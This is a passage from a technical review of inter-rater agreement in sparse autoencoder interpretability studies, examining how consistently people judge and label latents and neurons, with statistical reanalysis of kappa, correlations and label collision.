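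The results include a grid that pairs a rater's verdict ("Yes", "Maybe" or "No") on a latent from a Gated SAE with the same rater's verdict on a different latent, from a standard SAE at the same place in the model. Researchers use the same kind of grid to calculate kappa, so a hurried reader could mistake this one for a measure of agreement between raters. A kappa calculated from it would show whether one person tends to give two separate latents the same verdict, perhaps because that person is lenient or because latents in that layer are easy to interpret.

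The pairing works well for comparing the two kinds of SAE. With "No" counted as 0, "Maybe" as 1 and "Yes" as 2, Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average than standard ones, with a 90% interval from 0 to 0.26 and a *p*-value of 0.060. The difference was 0.40 for SAEs trained on the outputs of the model's MLP layers, and close to zero for those trained on the attention layers or on the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. The researchers concluded that Gated latents were at least comparable to standard ones.

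The Gated SAE study also used the Friedman test, which ranks the raters within each layer and site, to check whether some gave consistently higher verdicts than others. The *p*-value was 0.03 for Gemma and 0.13 for Pythia, which the study described as weak evidence that raters differed. Since the latents were random draws from the same SAEs, a consistent gap suggests that some raters were more lenient. The study did not measure agreement any more directly than this.

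The raters' leniency did not obviously affect their comparison of Gated and standard latents. When the researchers ran the same test on the gap between the two kinds, the *p*-value for Gemma was 0.76, so there was no sign that raters disagreed about which was better. For Pythia it was 0.05, so disagreement is harder to rule out.

In July 2024, much the same team ran a larger study comparing Gated SAEs with TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents on each token, and JumpReLU SAEs, which set a latent to zero unless it passes a learned threshold. Five raters each judged one latent from each of 81 SAEs trained on the model Gemma 2 9B, for a total of 405 ratings. They found the three kinds about equally interpretable.

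Very likely, no latent in this study had more than one rater. The team closely followed the Gated SAE study's procedure, and each dictionary had about 131,000 latents. If the team drew each rater's latents separately at random, the chance that any two of the five raters shared a latent was under 1%.

The team could have measured agreement between raters with the same amount of work. If all five raters had judged the same latent from each SAE, the 405 ratings would have included 810 pairs of verdicts on the same latent. But each kind of SAE would have had 27 latents instead of 135, so the averages would have been less precise. Giving raters separate latents was probably the right choice for comparing SAEs.

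Raters in both studies also typed a short explanation whenever they had one. They must have written several hundred of these labels across 747 ratings, but no latent has two labels to compare.

### One verdict from two people

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied latents from the attention layers of three language models. After excluding latents that were almost never active, two of the authors "collectively inspected" 30 randomly chosen latents from each of 14 SAEs. This produced one verdict per latent, whether the two looked at every latent together and settled any disagreement before recording the verdict, or divided the latents between them and gave no second opinions. The word "collectively" could mean either.

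To count as interpretable, a latent needed a clear pattern, such as one that appeared in all 20 of its strongest examples and in random examples from lower activations. The share of latents that passed ranged from 60% in one layer of GPT-2 Small to 97% in three others, and averaged 80% across the model's 12 layers.

For the layer where raters accepted 60% of the latents, Kissane and colleagues give a 95% interval of 40.6% to 77.3%. This interval covers only the sampling error from choosing 30 latents, and assumes that the verdicts on those latents are right. Two raters with a lower bar could have accepted 25 of the same 30 latents, or 83%, which is outside the interval.

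Kissane and colleagues expected raters to err in both directions, by being too confident in a neat interpretation or by missing an abstract one. One latent that Bricken and colleagues studied shows how the second error can happen. It is active on some strings of base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, and at first the researchers saw no rule for which ones. After looking more closely, they noticed that the strings that activate it tend to decode into readable text. A rater with a few minutes per latent would probably have missed this pattern and answered "No".

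The headline claim of Kissane and colleagues also depends on this kind of reading. They inspected the ten latents most closely tied to each of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between tokens, and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. The estimate required someone to interpret the latents and then decide whether the interpretations were related, and a second reader could have disagreed at either step.

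### Averages from an unstated number of raters

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, asked people to rate latents and neurons from the small model Pythia-70M on a scale from 0 to 100. Some of the latents and neurons were random. Others were the 30 with the largest estimated effect on one of two tasks. These are the average ratings for interpretability:

| How the units were chosen | Neurons | Latents |
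|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Largest effect on matching a verb to its subject | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Largest effect on identifying a profession from a biography | 36.0 | 81.5 |

The middle row of the original table is labeled "agreement", which means grammatical agreement between subject and verb (as in choosing "is" or "are"), not agreement between raters.

The appendix on these ratings gives neither the total number of raters nor the number who rated each latent. The averages don't show how closely raters agreed, because ratings of 20 and 85 have the same average, 52.5, as ratings of 52 and 53. Raters also wrote a description of each latent, and these descriptions are more useful than the averages for studying agreement.

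Marks and colleagues call the raters crowdworkers, but they recruited them from the Slack channel of ARENA, whose members are machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety. They warn that this choice certainly influenced the results, and that annotations of latents from a random sample of people would probably have varied more. The warning seems right, though they did not test it.

They also noticed that raters tended to describe a latent by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlook grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. This makes the middle row of the table harder to interpret, because many of the latents that matter for matching verbs to subjects are grammatical. A rater could have found such a latent very interpretable but been wrong about what it responds to.

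In the same work, Marks and colleagues used human judgements of latents to make a classifier rely less on gender. They first trained it to identify professions from biographies in which gender perfectly predicted profession, so it learned to rely heavily on gender. A person then read the latents that influenced it most and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced test data, the classifier's accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while the accuracy of its answers as predictions of gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The person's judgements were good enough for this purpose, but another person might have removed different latents and done just as well.

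### What a comparison of averages can support

A simple model of a rating shows why these designs work for comparing methods but not for measuring agreement:

$$y_{ir} = q_i + b_r + e_{ir}$$

Here *y* is the score that rater *r* gives latent *i*, *q* is how clear the latent is, *b* is the rater's general leniency, and *e* is everything particular to that rater's view of that latent, including mistakes. When the same rater scores latents from two kinds of SAE, *b* cancels out of the difference in scores. The *e* terms tend to average out over many latents if the rater isn't biased towards one kind. This leaves the difference in clarity between the two kinds, which the Gated SAE study set out to estimate.

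Agreement depends on how large the variation in *q* is compared with the variation in *e*. A study with one rating per latent measures only their sum, so its data can't show whether a rater's scores mostly reflect real differences between latents or personal quirks.

Not knowing how well raters agree also weakens the comparisons, especially those that find no difference. If raters answered half the questions at random, a real gap between two kinds of SAE would look half as large. So when raters find several kinds of SAE about equally interpretable, the latents may be equally clear, or the ratings may be too noisy to show a difference. This is much less of a problem for the large gap that Bricken and colleagues found, since noise would have made it smaller.

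However, Bricken and colleagues relied on one rater, so the gap they found between methods might depend on that person's idea of a good interpretation. The Gated SAE study used several raters, and the researchers checked whether the gap between methods appeared for each of them.

Absolute figures, such as 80% of latents being interpretable, have weaker support than comparisons. Leniency doesn't cancel out of them, and the raters in these studies were answering different questions:

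| Study | What the rater had to judge | People behind each verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | How well an interpretation fits the tokens and output words, and how specific it is | One |
| Marks and colleagues | How interpretable the latent is, from 0 to 100 | Not stated |
| Gated SAE study | Whether some explanation fits, especially for the strongest examples | One |
| Kissane and colleagues | Whether there is a clear explanation, at both high and low activations | One or two, with a single verdict |
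| JumpReLU follow-up | Whether the latent is mostly monosemantic | Almost certainly one |

These differences affect the verdicts. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) lists several tests researchers use to decide whether a unit has a single meaning, including whether it responds to a coherent set of inputs, whether a short description fits it, and whether it can be split into smaller parts. A unit can pass one test and fail another. For example, in the smallest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained, one latent covers all base64 text. Most raters would accept it because it has an obvious short description. But it splits into three latents in a dictionary eight times as large, and into many more in a larger one, so a rater who thinks a single meaning should be indivisible could reasonably reject the original latent.

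### The newer claims about neurons

The 2026 result in favour of neurons from Arora and colleagues is about sparsity, which researchers can measure without asking anyone what a neuron means. A set of neurons could be very sparse and still be hard for people to interpret, so the result doesn't settle how much verdicts depend on the judge.

Cammarata's 90% estimate is a claim about meaning, so it depends on someone's judgement of what belongs together. Nanda objected to several of the examples, a rare case of two specialists publicly judging the same units. But Nanda had already seen Cammarata's interpretations, so his judgement wasn't blind, and objections to a few examples can't show how often the two would disagree in general.

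It is also unclear why Cammarata's result looks so different from the median score of 0 that Jermyn gave neurons in 2023. They studied different models, and Cammarata counted the positive and negative sides of a neuron separately, whereas the neurons Jermyn scored have no negative side. They may also have different ideas of what counts as one meaning. To find out how much of the gap comes from the judges, both would have to score the same neurons without seeing each other's answers.

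## When several people judge the same latent, how closely do their judgements match?

A few studies from 2025 and 2026 had two or more people judge the same latents separately. Most used the human judgements to check a language model's, so they report agreement between people and the model in detail, but agreement among the people briefly or not at all. Agreement among the people, where it is reported or can be calculated, ranges from near-perfect to poor, depending mostly on the question they were asked.

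### Two researchers rate a machine's interpretation

*From Input to Output* gives the most complete figures. It introduces DAFI, an agent that uses a language model to describe what activates a latent, which output words the latent promotes, and how the two are connected. For example, DAFI's interpretation of a latent that responds to tourism and promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia" is that the latent links tourism to specific destinations. The study's two researchers read DAFI's interpretations of 40 latents without seeing each other's answers or the scores from the language model that judges DAFI's output.

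The two researchers rated the plausibility of each connection from 1 to 5. The Spearman correlation, which compares how they ranked the latents, was 0.865. Weighted kappa, with squared penalties for disagreement, was 0.841. Their ratings were within one point of each other for 37 of the 40 latents. When 4 or 5 counted as a pass, they agreed on whether 37 of the 40 latents passed, with a kappa of 0.826.

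The choice of latents raised kappa a little. The sample deliberately included latents with low, middle and high scores from DAFI's judge, so it contained plenty of good and bad interpretations. A kappa of 0.826 with 92.5% agreement implies 57% agreement by chance, which is consistent with two raters each giving the more common verdict to about 69% of the latents. In the full pool of 250 latents, 80% passed all of DAFI's tests. If the researchers had passed 80% and still disagreed on 7.5%, kappa would have been about 0.77.

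The share of ratings within one point deserves less weight, because it can be high even when raters don't agree about anything. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), nine evaluators rated a system for interpreting a variational autoencoder, a different kind of network, on seven qualities such as faithfulness and specificity. On average, 78.4% of their ratings were within one point and 32.1% were identical, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.021. Choosing at random among three neighbouring points on the scale would give about the same percentages, 78% and 33%. The paper attributes the low alpha to differences in strictness between evaluators with different expertise. That may be right, but none of the coefficients it reports separates strictness from noise. This kind of guessing can't explain the DAFI ratings, because their rank correlation is high.

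The two researchers agreed less when they had to say how a latent's inputs and outputs were related. They chose "Equivalent" if both expressed the same concept, "Shift" if the concepts differed but had a supported link, and "Break" if the evidence showed no link. They gave the same answer for 28 latents, or 70.0%, and kappa was 0.576. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the agreement expected by chance:

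$$P_e = \frac{P_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa} = \frac{0.700 - 0.576}{1 - 0.576} \approx 0.29$$

This is below one third, the lowest chance agreement possible if both researchers had used the three answers at the same overall rates, which occurs only when each answer is equally common. So one researcher must have chosen some answers more often than the other did, and at least some of the disagreement came from drawing the boundaries between answers in different places. These boundaries are hard to draw. For example, the paper classifies a latent that responds to construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone" as Equivalent, but one that responds to legal citations and promotes "statutes" and "amended" as Shift.

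With only 40 latents, the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 82% for the 70% agreement and from about 0.38 to 0.78 for kappa.

The more important limitation is that both researchers judged a machine's interpretation rather than writing their own. They did rate how well DAFI's descriptions fitted each latent's inputs and outputs, which is closer to judging what the latent represents, but the paper reports no agreement figures for those ratings.

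DAFI's judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with the two researchers about as well as they agreed with each other. It gave the same pass-or-fail verdict as the first researcher on 38 latents and as the second on 37. Its rank correlations with them, 0.809 and 0.777, were slightly lower than the correlation between the two researchers. The judge agreed less well with another language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, matching 80.4% of its pass-or-fail verdicts, although that comparison used the larger pool.

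### Picking out the passage that doesn't belong

Paulo and Belrose asked people to read five passages of 32 tokens each and pick out the "intruder", the one that does not activate the latent. The other four activate it at similar strengths, and their activating tokens are highlighted. The intruder activates other latents, and its highlights are on random tokens. Raters neither saw an interpretation of the latent nor had to give one. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

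Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves. They saw latents in random order, to limit how much one question about a latent could help them with the next. Human accuracy averaged 64% over 105 latents, and 78% when the passages came from the top tenth of the activation range. Accuracy was above 80% for a third of the latents and below 30% for one in seven.

Across 40 latents, two people's accuracy had a correlation of 0.87, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.77 to 0.93, so the latents that one person found easy were mostly easy for the other. The accuracy of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a correlation of 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's.

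The correlation of 0.87 is surprisingly high, because each latent had only three to five questions and luck has a large effect on so few. A rough calculation shows how large. Suppose the latents' true accuracies average 0.64 with a standard deviation of 0.25, which fits the results for the 105 latents. The variance from real differences is then 0.0625, and with four questions per latent, luck adds about 0.042. Two equally skilled people answering separate questions should then have a correlation of about

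$$\frac{0.0625}{0.0625 + 0.042} \approx 0.60$$

The most likely explanation for the higher figure is that both people answered the same questions, so an unusually easy set of passages raised both scores. The 40 latents may also have varied more than the full set. If the questions were the same, the 0.87 partly reflects agreement about those passages and would probably be lower with new ones.

Two people can also find the same intruder for different reasons. If four passages describe football injuries and the fifth describes a recipe, one person may think the latent represents sport and the other injuries, but both will choose the recipe. The task therefore measures whether people can see a pattern, but not whether they see the same one. An intruder might even stand out only because its highlights are on odd words, though this clue can't be reliable, since accuracy was close to chance for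 some latents.

The raters had designed the task, so they were about as expert as possible. Other people might agree less, as paid workers did in Oikarinen and colleagues' study of image neurons.

In the July 2025 version of the work, Paulo and Belrose reported a human accuracy of 65% on 56 latents. The 2026 version has nearly twice as many latents, but the comparison between two people still uses 40 latents and the correlation is unchanged.

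### Predicting which texts will activate a latent

For each of 30 latents in the *C²R* user study, three annotators read highlighted texts that activate the latent and summarized the pattern in a sentence. They then chose which of 15 new texts they expected to activate it. GPT-5-mini received the same texts.

The paper's comparisons are all with the model:

| | Predictions matching GPT-5-mini | Predictions that differ, out of 450 | Correlation of scores with GPT-5-mini |
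|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 97.8% | 10 | 0.74 |
| Annotator 2 | 96.7% | 15 | 0.63 |
| Annotator 3 | 97.6% | 11 | 0.86 |

These figures set a minimum for agreement between the annotators. Each prediction is a yes or a no, so two annotators disagree on a text only when exactly one of them differs from the model. Annotators 1 and 2 therefore disagreed on at most 25 texts, annotators 1 and 3 on at most 21, and annotators 2 and 3 on at most 26. Every pair matched on at least 94% of the 450 texts, and on more if they often differed from the model on the same texts.

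A 94% match would be good agreement even after correcting for chance. Kappa would be about 0.87 if the annotators expected the latent to be active on a third of the texts, and about 0.68 if they expected it to be active on a tenth.

But most of the texts were probably easy to judge. The paper prints one set of 15 that the model received for a latent with a label about round or circular shapes. Several texts mention circular objects, and most of the others are about unrelated things, such as Facebook or a customer who has changed their mind. The only obvious near miss mentions the "eleventh round" of a competition. If one person thought the latent represented roundness and another thought it represented the word "round" in any sense, they might differ only on that text and match on the other 14, or 93%, despite disagreeing about what the latent represents.

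The average correlation of 0.74 looks low beside a 97.3% match, but the two figures measure different things. The match rate compares individual predictions. The correlation compares scores for whole latents, where a latent's score is the share of its 15 predictions that turned out to be right. In the paper's main evaluation, scores averaged about 0.92 for the two kinds of SAE from which the 30 latents came. With most scores squeezed near the top, small differences matter a lot. For two sets of scores with the same variance,

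$$r = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{difference})}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{scores})}$$

Suppose a person and the model differ on 12 of the 450 predictions (a 97.3% match). Each difference is in a separate latent, and half of them raise the person's score while half lower it. If scores are counted in texts, the variance of the difference across the 30 latents is 12/30, or 0.4. The correlation is then 0.80 if the latents' scores have a standard deviation of one text, and 0.98 if it is three texts. The annotators' modest correlations may therefore be due more to the latents having similar scores than to the annotators disagreeing with the model.

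### Predicting how strongly a latent responds

People did much worse when they had to predict how strongly a latent would activate. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) surveyed 16 people about two latents from an SAE trained on an image model. The participants described what each latent responded to, then predicted its activation on parts of other images, on a scale from 0 to 2. Their score was the correlation between their predictions and the real activations.

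Most of the people recognised the first latent as "branches" and the second as "water", as the language model Gemma did. But their scores averaged 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for Gemma. The standard deviations of the people's scores were 0.15 and 0.31, which Chiaburu and colleagues describe as a fairly high rate of disagreement.

A spread in scores is only indirect evidence of disagreement, because it shows that some people were more accurate than others, while two people with the same score may have made different mistakes. If their correlations with the real activations are *r₁* and *r₂*, the correlation between their predictions can be anywhere in the range

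$$r_1 r_2 \pm \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

For two people with the average score on the water latent, the correlation between their predictions could be anywhere from −0.22 to 1. If their mistakes were unrelated, it would be about 0.39, and for the branches latent it would be about 0.26. These rough estimates suggest that people who chose the same word for a latent could still make quite different predictions.

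Results from the 6 of 20 test images in which the latent was inactive everywhere support the same conclusion. Seven of the 16 people got all or nearly all of these images right, and Chiaburu and colleagues found their descriptions more detailed than the rest. The other nine predicted activity where there was none, as one would expect if their labels were too broad.

It is hard to say how much of the contrast with *C²R* comes from the difference in tasks. The *C²R* annotators gave one yes-or-no answer for each text, and many of the texts were unrelated to the latent. Participants in the image survey judged strength and location, which people can easily get wrong even when they have the right general idea. The survey also covered only two latents, either of which could be unusual.

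### Crowd votes and specialists

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) report by far the largest set of human judgements, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. They made 1,000 pairs of units, mostly SAE latents from image models but also some ordinary neurons, and showed the 16 images that activated each unit most strongly. Three Mechanical Turk workers, out of 71 in total, saw each pair and chose the set of images that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing".

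This design could have given a precise estimate of agreement, but Pach and colleagues report only the majority choice for each pair, and the data files they planned to release also contain only that choice. Three people choosing between two options always produce a majority, so we can infer little about agreement from it. If all three guessed at random, they would split two to one on 75% of the pairs.

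Pach and colleagues used the majority choices to test an automated score for how similar a unit's images are. The majority nearly always chose the higher-scoring unit when the two units in a pair had very different scores, but only 56% of the time when the scores differed by less than 0.1. The workers' individual votes would show whether they were guessing on these close pairs or agreeing with one another about something the score doesn't capture.

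There is even less evidence from specialists. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) mentions earlier work in which pathologists interpreted latents from Virchow2, a model for tissue images, but doesn't report how often they agreed. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026) is about named latents for grading prostate cancer, and cites research on how consistently specialists diagnose one of the tissue patterns. That research measures agreement about tissue, and pathologists who give every slide the same grade could still disagree about what a latent responds to.

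In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), MedGemma, a medical AI model, wrote the latent descriptions. Chiaburu and colleagues cite a protein study that checked latents with automated scores and a database of protein functions. Specialists might agree more than other people because they share a precise vocabulary, or less because they notice more distinctions. None of this work shows which is true.

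The table lists the studies in which several people judged the same latents.

| Study | Raters | Latents | Question | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Input to Output* | Two SAE researchers | 40 | How plausible is the machine's account of the link between inputs and outputs? | Weighted kappa 0.841; Spearman correlation 0.865 |
| *From Input to Output* | The same two | 40 | Are the inputs and outputs equivalent, shifted or unconnected? | 70.0%; kappa 0.576 |
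| Paulo and Belrose | Two people | 40 | Which of five passages does not activate the latent? | Correlation of 0.87 between their accuracies |
| *C²R* | Three annotators | 30 | Which of 15 texts will activate the latent? | Not reported; at least 94% for every pair, from their matches with GPT-5-mini |
| Chiaburu and colleagues | 16 survey participants | 2 | How active will the latent be on each part of an image? | Not reported; standard deviations of accuracy scores 0.15 and 0.31 |
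| Pach and colleagues | Three crowd workers per pair | 1,000 pairs, including some neurons | Which set of images looks more focused on one thing? | Not reported; majority choice only |

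## How often do people write the same label for the same latent?

No published study appears to have had several people label the same language-model latents from the evidence alone and then compared their labels. The three *C²R* annotators wrote 90 sentences about the same 30 latents, which would be enough for a small comparison, but the paper doesn't compare them with one another. In the survey by Chiaburu and colleagues, most participants used the same word for a given latent, but the survey covered only two latents, both fairly obvious and both from an image model.

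The nearest evidence also comes from image models. It suggests that different people often describe the same unit in noticeably different words, and that the usual measures can't show how often they mean different things.

### Four people, two models and 100 image latents

In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected descriptions of 100 latents from a transcoder (a variant of the SAE) that they trained on the image model DINOv3. They were comparing three ways of generating pictures that activate a latent. MACO adjusts pixels directly, DiffExplainer searches for a prompt to give an image generator, and their own method, EnergyDPS, steers an image generator with the latent's activation.

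For each latent and method, a rater saw a grid of four generated pictures without the method's name or any label. The rater wrote a short description of what the pictures shared and scored how clear it was, from 1 to 4. Four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, did this. Zhou and colleagues then used CLIP, a model that represents text and images as lists of numbers, to measure how widely the descriptions of each latent were scattered around their average. A lower figure means more similar descriptions.

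| Method | Person 1's average score | Person 2's | Person 3's | Person 4's | Spread of descriptions, people and models together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 2.77 | 1.97 | 1.02 | 2.31 | 0.2917 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.77 | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.31 | 0.2643 |
| EnergyDPS | 2.90 | 2.31 | 3.57 | 2.73 | 0.2505 |

Only the last column measures agreement on descriptions, and there is no separate figure for the people. The six raters are four people and two models, so only 6 of the 15 pairs are between people. Another 8 pair a person with a model, and one pairs the two models. If the models tend to phrase things alike, that lowers the spread without any two people agreeing more.

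The figures are easier to read as similarities. If all six descriptions count equally and each embedding has length 1, the average cosine similarity between two raters' descriptions is

$$\bar{c} = 1 - \tfrac{6}{5}V$$

where *V* is the spread. This gives about 0.65 for MACO, 0.68 for DiffExplainer and 0.70 for EnergyDPS. Whether 0.70 is high depends on how similar the descriptions of two different latents would be, and Zhou and colleagues don't report that. Embedding models often give unrelated short phrases a fairly high similarity, so the true floor could be well above zero.

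Zhou and colleagues weighted each description by the rater's clarity score. Suppose three raters write "wings" and give the grid a clarity score of 4, while the other three write "blurry texture" and give it a 1. With equal weights, each group has half the total weight, and the spread is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, times the squared distance between the two descriptions. With the scores as weights, the "wings" group has 12 of the 15 points, or 80%, and the spread is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, times the same squared distance. The weighting alone lowers the spread by 36%.

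The weighting reasonably discounts guesses, but it also hides much of the disagreement between someone who sees nothing to name and someone who sees wings. It also affects the three methods differently. Person 3 must have given nearly every MACO grid a score of 1, so that person's descriptions carry roughly 8% of the weight for MACO and 20% for EnergyDPS, compared with 17% for both under equal weights. EnergyDPS might still come first without the weights, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

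It is also unclear whose descriptions the spread covers. The human scores in the main results, 1.92, 1.95 and 2.92 for the three methods, are averages for only the first three people. Including the fourth person changes the averages to 2.02, 1.79 and 2.88 and puts MACO ahead of DiffExplainer.

### Several captions for the same image neuron

Neurons have far more independent labels than latents do. For *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), Mechanical Turk workers captioned about 20,000 neurons from seven image models. For each neuron, three workers each saw the 15 images that activated it most, with the active regions highlighted, and wrote a sentence summarising what those regions showed. They had no earlier caption to copy and typically spent about 30 seconds on each neuron.

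The measure of agreement was BERTScore, which matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other. Average scores for the seven models ranged from 0.17 to 0.27. Scores this low probably come from the rescaled version of BERTScore, in which unrelated sentences score about 0 and identical texts score 1. If so, the captions had something in common but were usually far from interchangeable.

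Agreement varies across the published examples. For one neuron, the three workers wrote "the legs of animals", "legs of birds and animals" and "upper portion of animal legs". For another, they wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". The second set of labels may still reflect a shared pattern, since one worker may have listed the objects, another named their common shape, and the third described only the most memorable ones. BERTScore can't distinguish this from a case where the workers saw three unrelated things.

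The paper's captioning model, MILAN, matched the human captions better than the humans matched one another. On four networks it had not seen in training, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, while the workers' agreement was between 0.17 and 0.27. MILAN's captions were shorter than the workers' (2.7 words on average, compared with 4.5) and used a smaller vocabulary (about 1,000 different words, compared with 4,600). A short, generic caption can be fairly close to all three human captions even when those are far apart, so the higher scores don't make MILAN a better observer than the workers. For the same reason, a model's agreement with people is a poor estimate of how well people agree with each other.

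*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020) describes a similar exercise with more people per unit. Five crowd workers described nearly every one of 1,200 visualisations of units in an image model, first in at most three words and then in at most 15. The researchers averaged the word embeddings in each description and compared the averages. The longer descriptions were more alike, perhaps because more words help people convey the same idea. The similarity could also be an artefact, because averaging more words tends to blur what is distinctive about each description.

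The paper reports scores for five visualisations that workers found easy to describe and five they found difficult. For the longer descriptions, the average similarity was 0.42 in both groups. Workers variously described one of the difficult units as "long wooden beam", "cells" and "rainbow hued circle". Ten selected cases can't establish much, but they are a reason not to assume that a label that comes easily to one person will also occur to another.

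### The closest cases in language models

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) comes closest to a blind relabelling in a language model, although it doesn't describe its concepts as SAE latents. Nine annotators named concepts from lists of associated words, without seeing the names a language model had already given the concepts. They wrote 303 names, averaging 4.1 words, and the median concept had three annotators.

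In a second round, eight annotators rated names for 34 of the concepts. Each concept had five candidates: two human names, the machine-written name, and two distractors from related concepts. Annotators didn't know where the names came from and never rated their own. This is a good design, and the distractors serve much the same purpose as decoys in a comparison of labels. But it tests whether each name fits the words, and two names can fit the same words without meaning the same thing. The annotators also worked from word lists, so they never had to decide which part of a passage mattered or what to do with weak activations.

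People agree much more when they choose from a list. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), two experts separately assigned SAE latents to categories and agreed on 84.2% of them, with a kappa of 0.79. These figures imply 25% agreement by chance, about what two raters would get with four equally common categories. Both experts saw the same category suggestions from GPT-4o, so they may sometimes have agreed because both accepted its suggestion. They were also instructed to pick the dominant category when several applied, whereas people writing free text have to decide for themselves whether to mention a second meaning.

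Visitors to Neuronpedia can add their own explanations of a latent. The site began in 2023 as a game about neurons, in which players saw the existing explanations and then voted for one or wrote another. It rejected exact duplicates, so it could never record two players writing the same label, and players who agreed with an existing label could only vote for it after reading it. Counting distinct explanations would therefore overstate disagreement, and counting votes would overstate independent agreement. Some pages have only one explanation. For one Pythia-70M latent, it is "references to annotations and the process of annotating", which GPT-4o-mini wrote at the request of a bot.

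### One label for 101 latents

If someone ran the missing study and most of the labels matched, the result could still overstate agreement, because people use the same short labels for many different latents.

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) measures how often different latents have the same label. It uses the labels that Marks and colleagues released with their work on circuits, the groups of latents that together carry out a task. They cover 722 latents from two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. Each latent has one expert-written label, so we can't tell from them whether two people would label the same latent the same way. There are only 235 distinct labels, with an average length of 2.98 words, and 82.1% of the latents share a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", belongs to 101 latents.

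McCann expresses the problem in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. Picking out one latent from 722 takes log₂ 722, or 9.50 bits. If a label applies to *n* latents, then someone who has read it still needs log₂ *n* bits to tell which one it refers to. The average over all the latents is

$$H = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{722}\log_2 n_a = 2.85 \text{ bits}$$

where *n_a* is the number of latents with label *a*. "Plural nouns" alone contributes (101/722) × log₂ 101, or 0.93 bits, almost a third of the total. A label that two latents share contributes only 0.003, and a unique label contributes nothing. Since 2 to the power 2.85 is 7.2, the typical label leaves a reader about as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely latents. The labels supply the other 6.65 bits, or 70% of what it takes to identify a latent.

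The average label covers only 3.07 latents, fewer than the seven candidates, because more than half of the labels belong to a single latent each. The 20 most common labels cover half of the collection. Only 129 of the 722 latents have a label of their own, and 291 share theirs with at least nine others.

The 82.1% probably overstates how often labels would repeat in a random sample. Many of these latents come from circuits for matching a verb to its subject, and Marks and colleagues found that such circuits begin by detecting whether the subject is singular or plural. It would be strange if "plural nouns" didn't keep coming up. McCann likewise puts the heavier repetition in Gemma down largely to the number of its latents that come from one conceptual area. The 101 "plural nouns" latents are also spread over 18 locations in the two models, so someone who knows the location has fewer than six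 candidates on average. (The size of the collection is slightly uncertain too. McCann counts 470 latents from Gemma and 277 from Pythia and mentions one duplicate, which would leave 746, not 722.)

Counting only identical wording has the opposite effect. The collection has 18 latents with the label "promotes plural verbs", 14 with "predicts plural verbs" and 9 with "promotes plural verb forms". McCann's method treats these as three labels, though they seem to be one label for 41 latents. In a study of agreement, an exact-match rule would count a disagreement if one person wrote "promotes plural verbs" and another wrote "predicts plural verbs" for the same latent.

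Suppose two people relabel the whole collection and both write "plural nouns" for the same 101 latents. They agree perfectly on those latents, but a reader still can't tell the 101 apart. The usual correction for chance wouldn't reveal this problem. Shuffling all 722 labels at random would give a latent the same wording as before only about 3% of the time, so the agreement would look far better than chance. Decoys drawn from the other "plural nouns" latents would reveal it, because their labels would match every time.

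McCann proposes discrimination scoring, a test that would show when a label is too broad to distinguish a latent from similar ones. It pairs the latent with each of several others that are active on many of the same texts, and finds texts that activate only one of the two. A language model reads the label and rates how likely each text is to activate the first latent. If the label is "plural nouns" and both latents respond to plural nouns, the model should do no better than guessing, or 50%. A study of human labels could score each person's label this way before comparing them, and give less credit for a match when neither label distinguishes the latent from the others.

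The collection's notes field supplies some of the missing detail, limiting various "plural nouns" latents to algebra, to scientific writing or to nouns in a certain grammatical position. But only 70 latents have a note, and more than half of those notes contain a hedge such as "mostly" or "except". Two people could write the same label and disagree about everything in the notes. McCann expects machine-written labels to repeat even more than these do, but has not measured it.

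### What counts as the same label

The convergence rate also depends heavily on how alike two labels must be to count as a match. In an invented example, a latent responds to sentences such as "Take 200 mg of ibuprofen twice a day". One person labels it "names of medicines" and another labels it "instructions for taking medicine". These labels differ in both wording and meaning, since a list of painkillers fits only the first, but they would count as a match if sharing the topic of medicine were enough.

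Suppose a study has 100 latents with two labels each. For 10 latents the labels are identical, for 30 they are worded differently but mean the same thing, for 35 they are related like the medicine labels, and for 25 they have nothing in common. The study also includes decoys from latents on similar subjects.

| Rule for a match | Do the medicine labels match? | Real pairs that match | Decoys that match | Rate after correcting for decoys |
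|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | No | 10% | 2% | 8% |
| Same meaning | No | 40% | 5% | 37% |
| Same subject | Yes | 75% | 60% | 38% |

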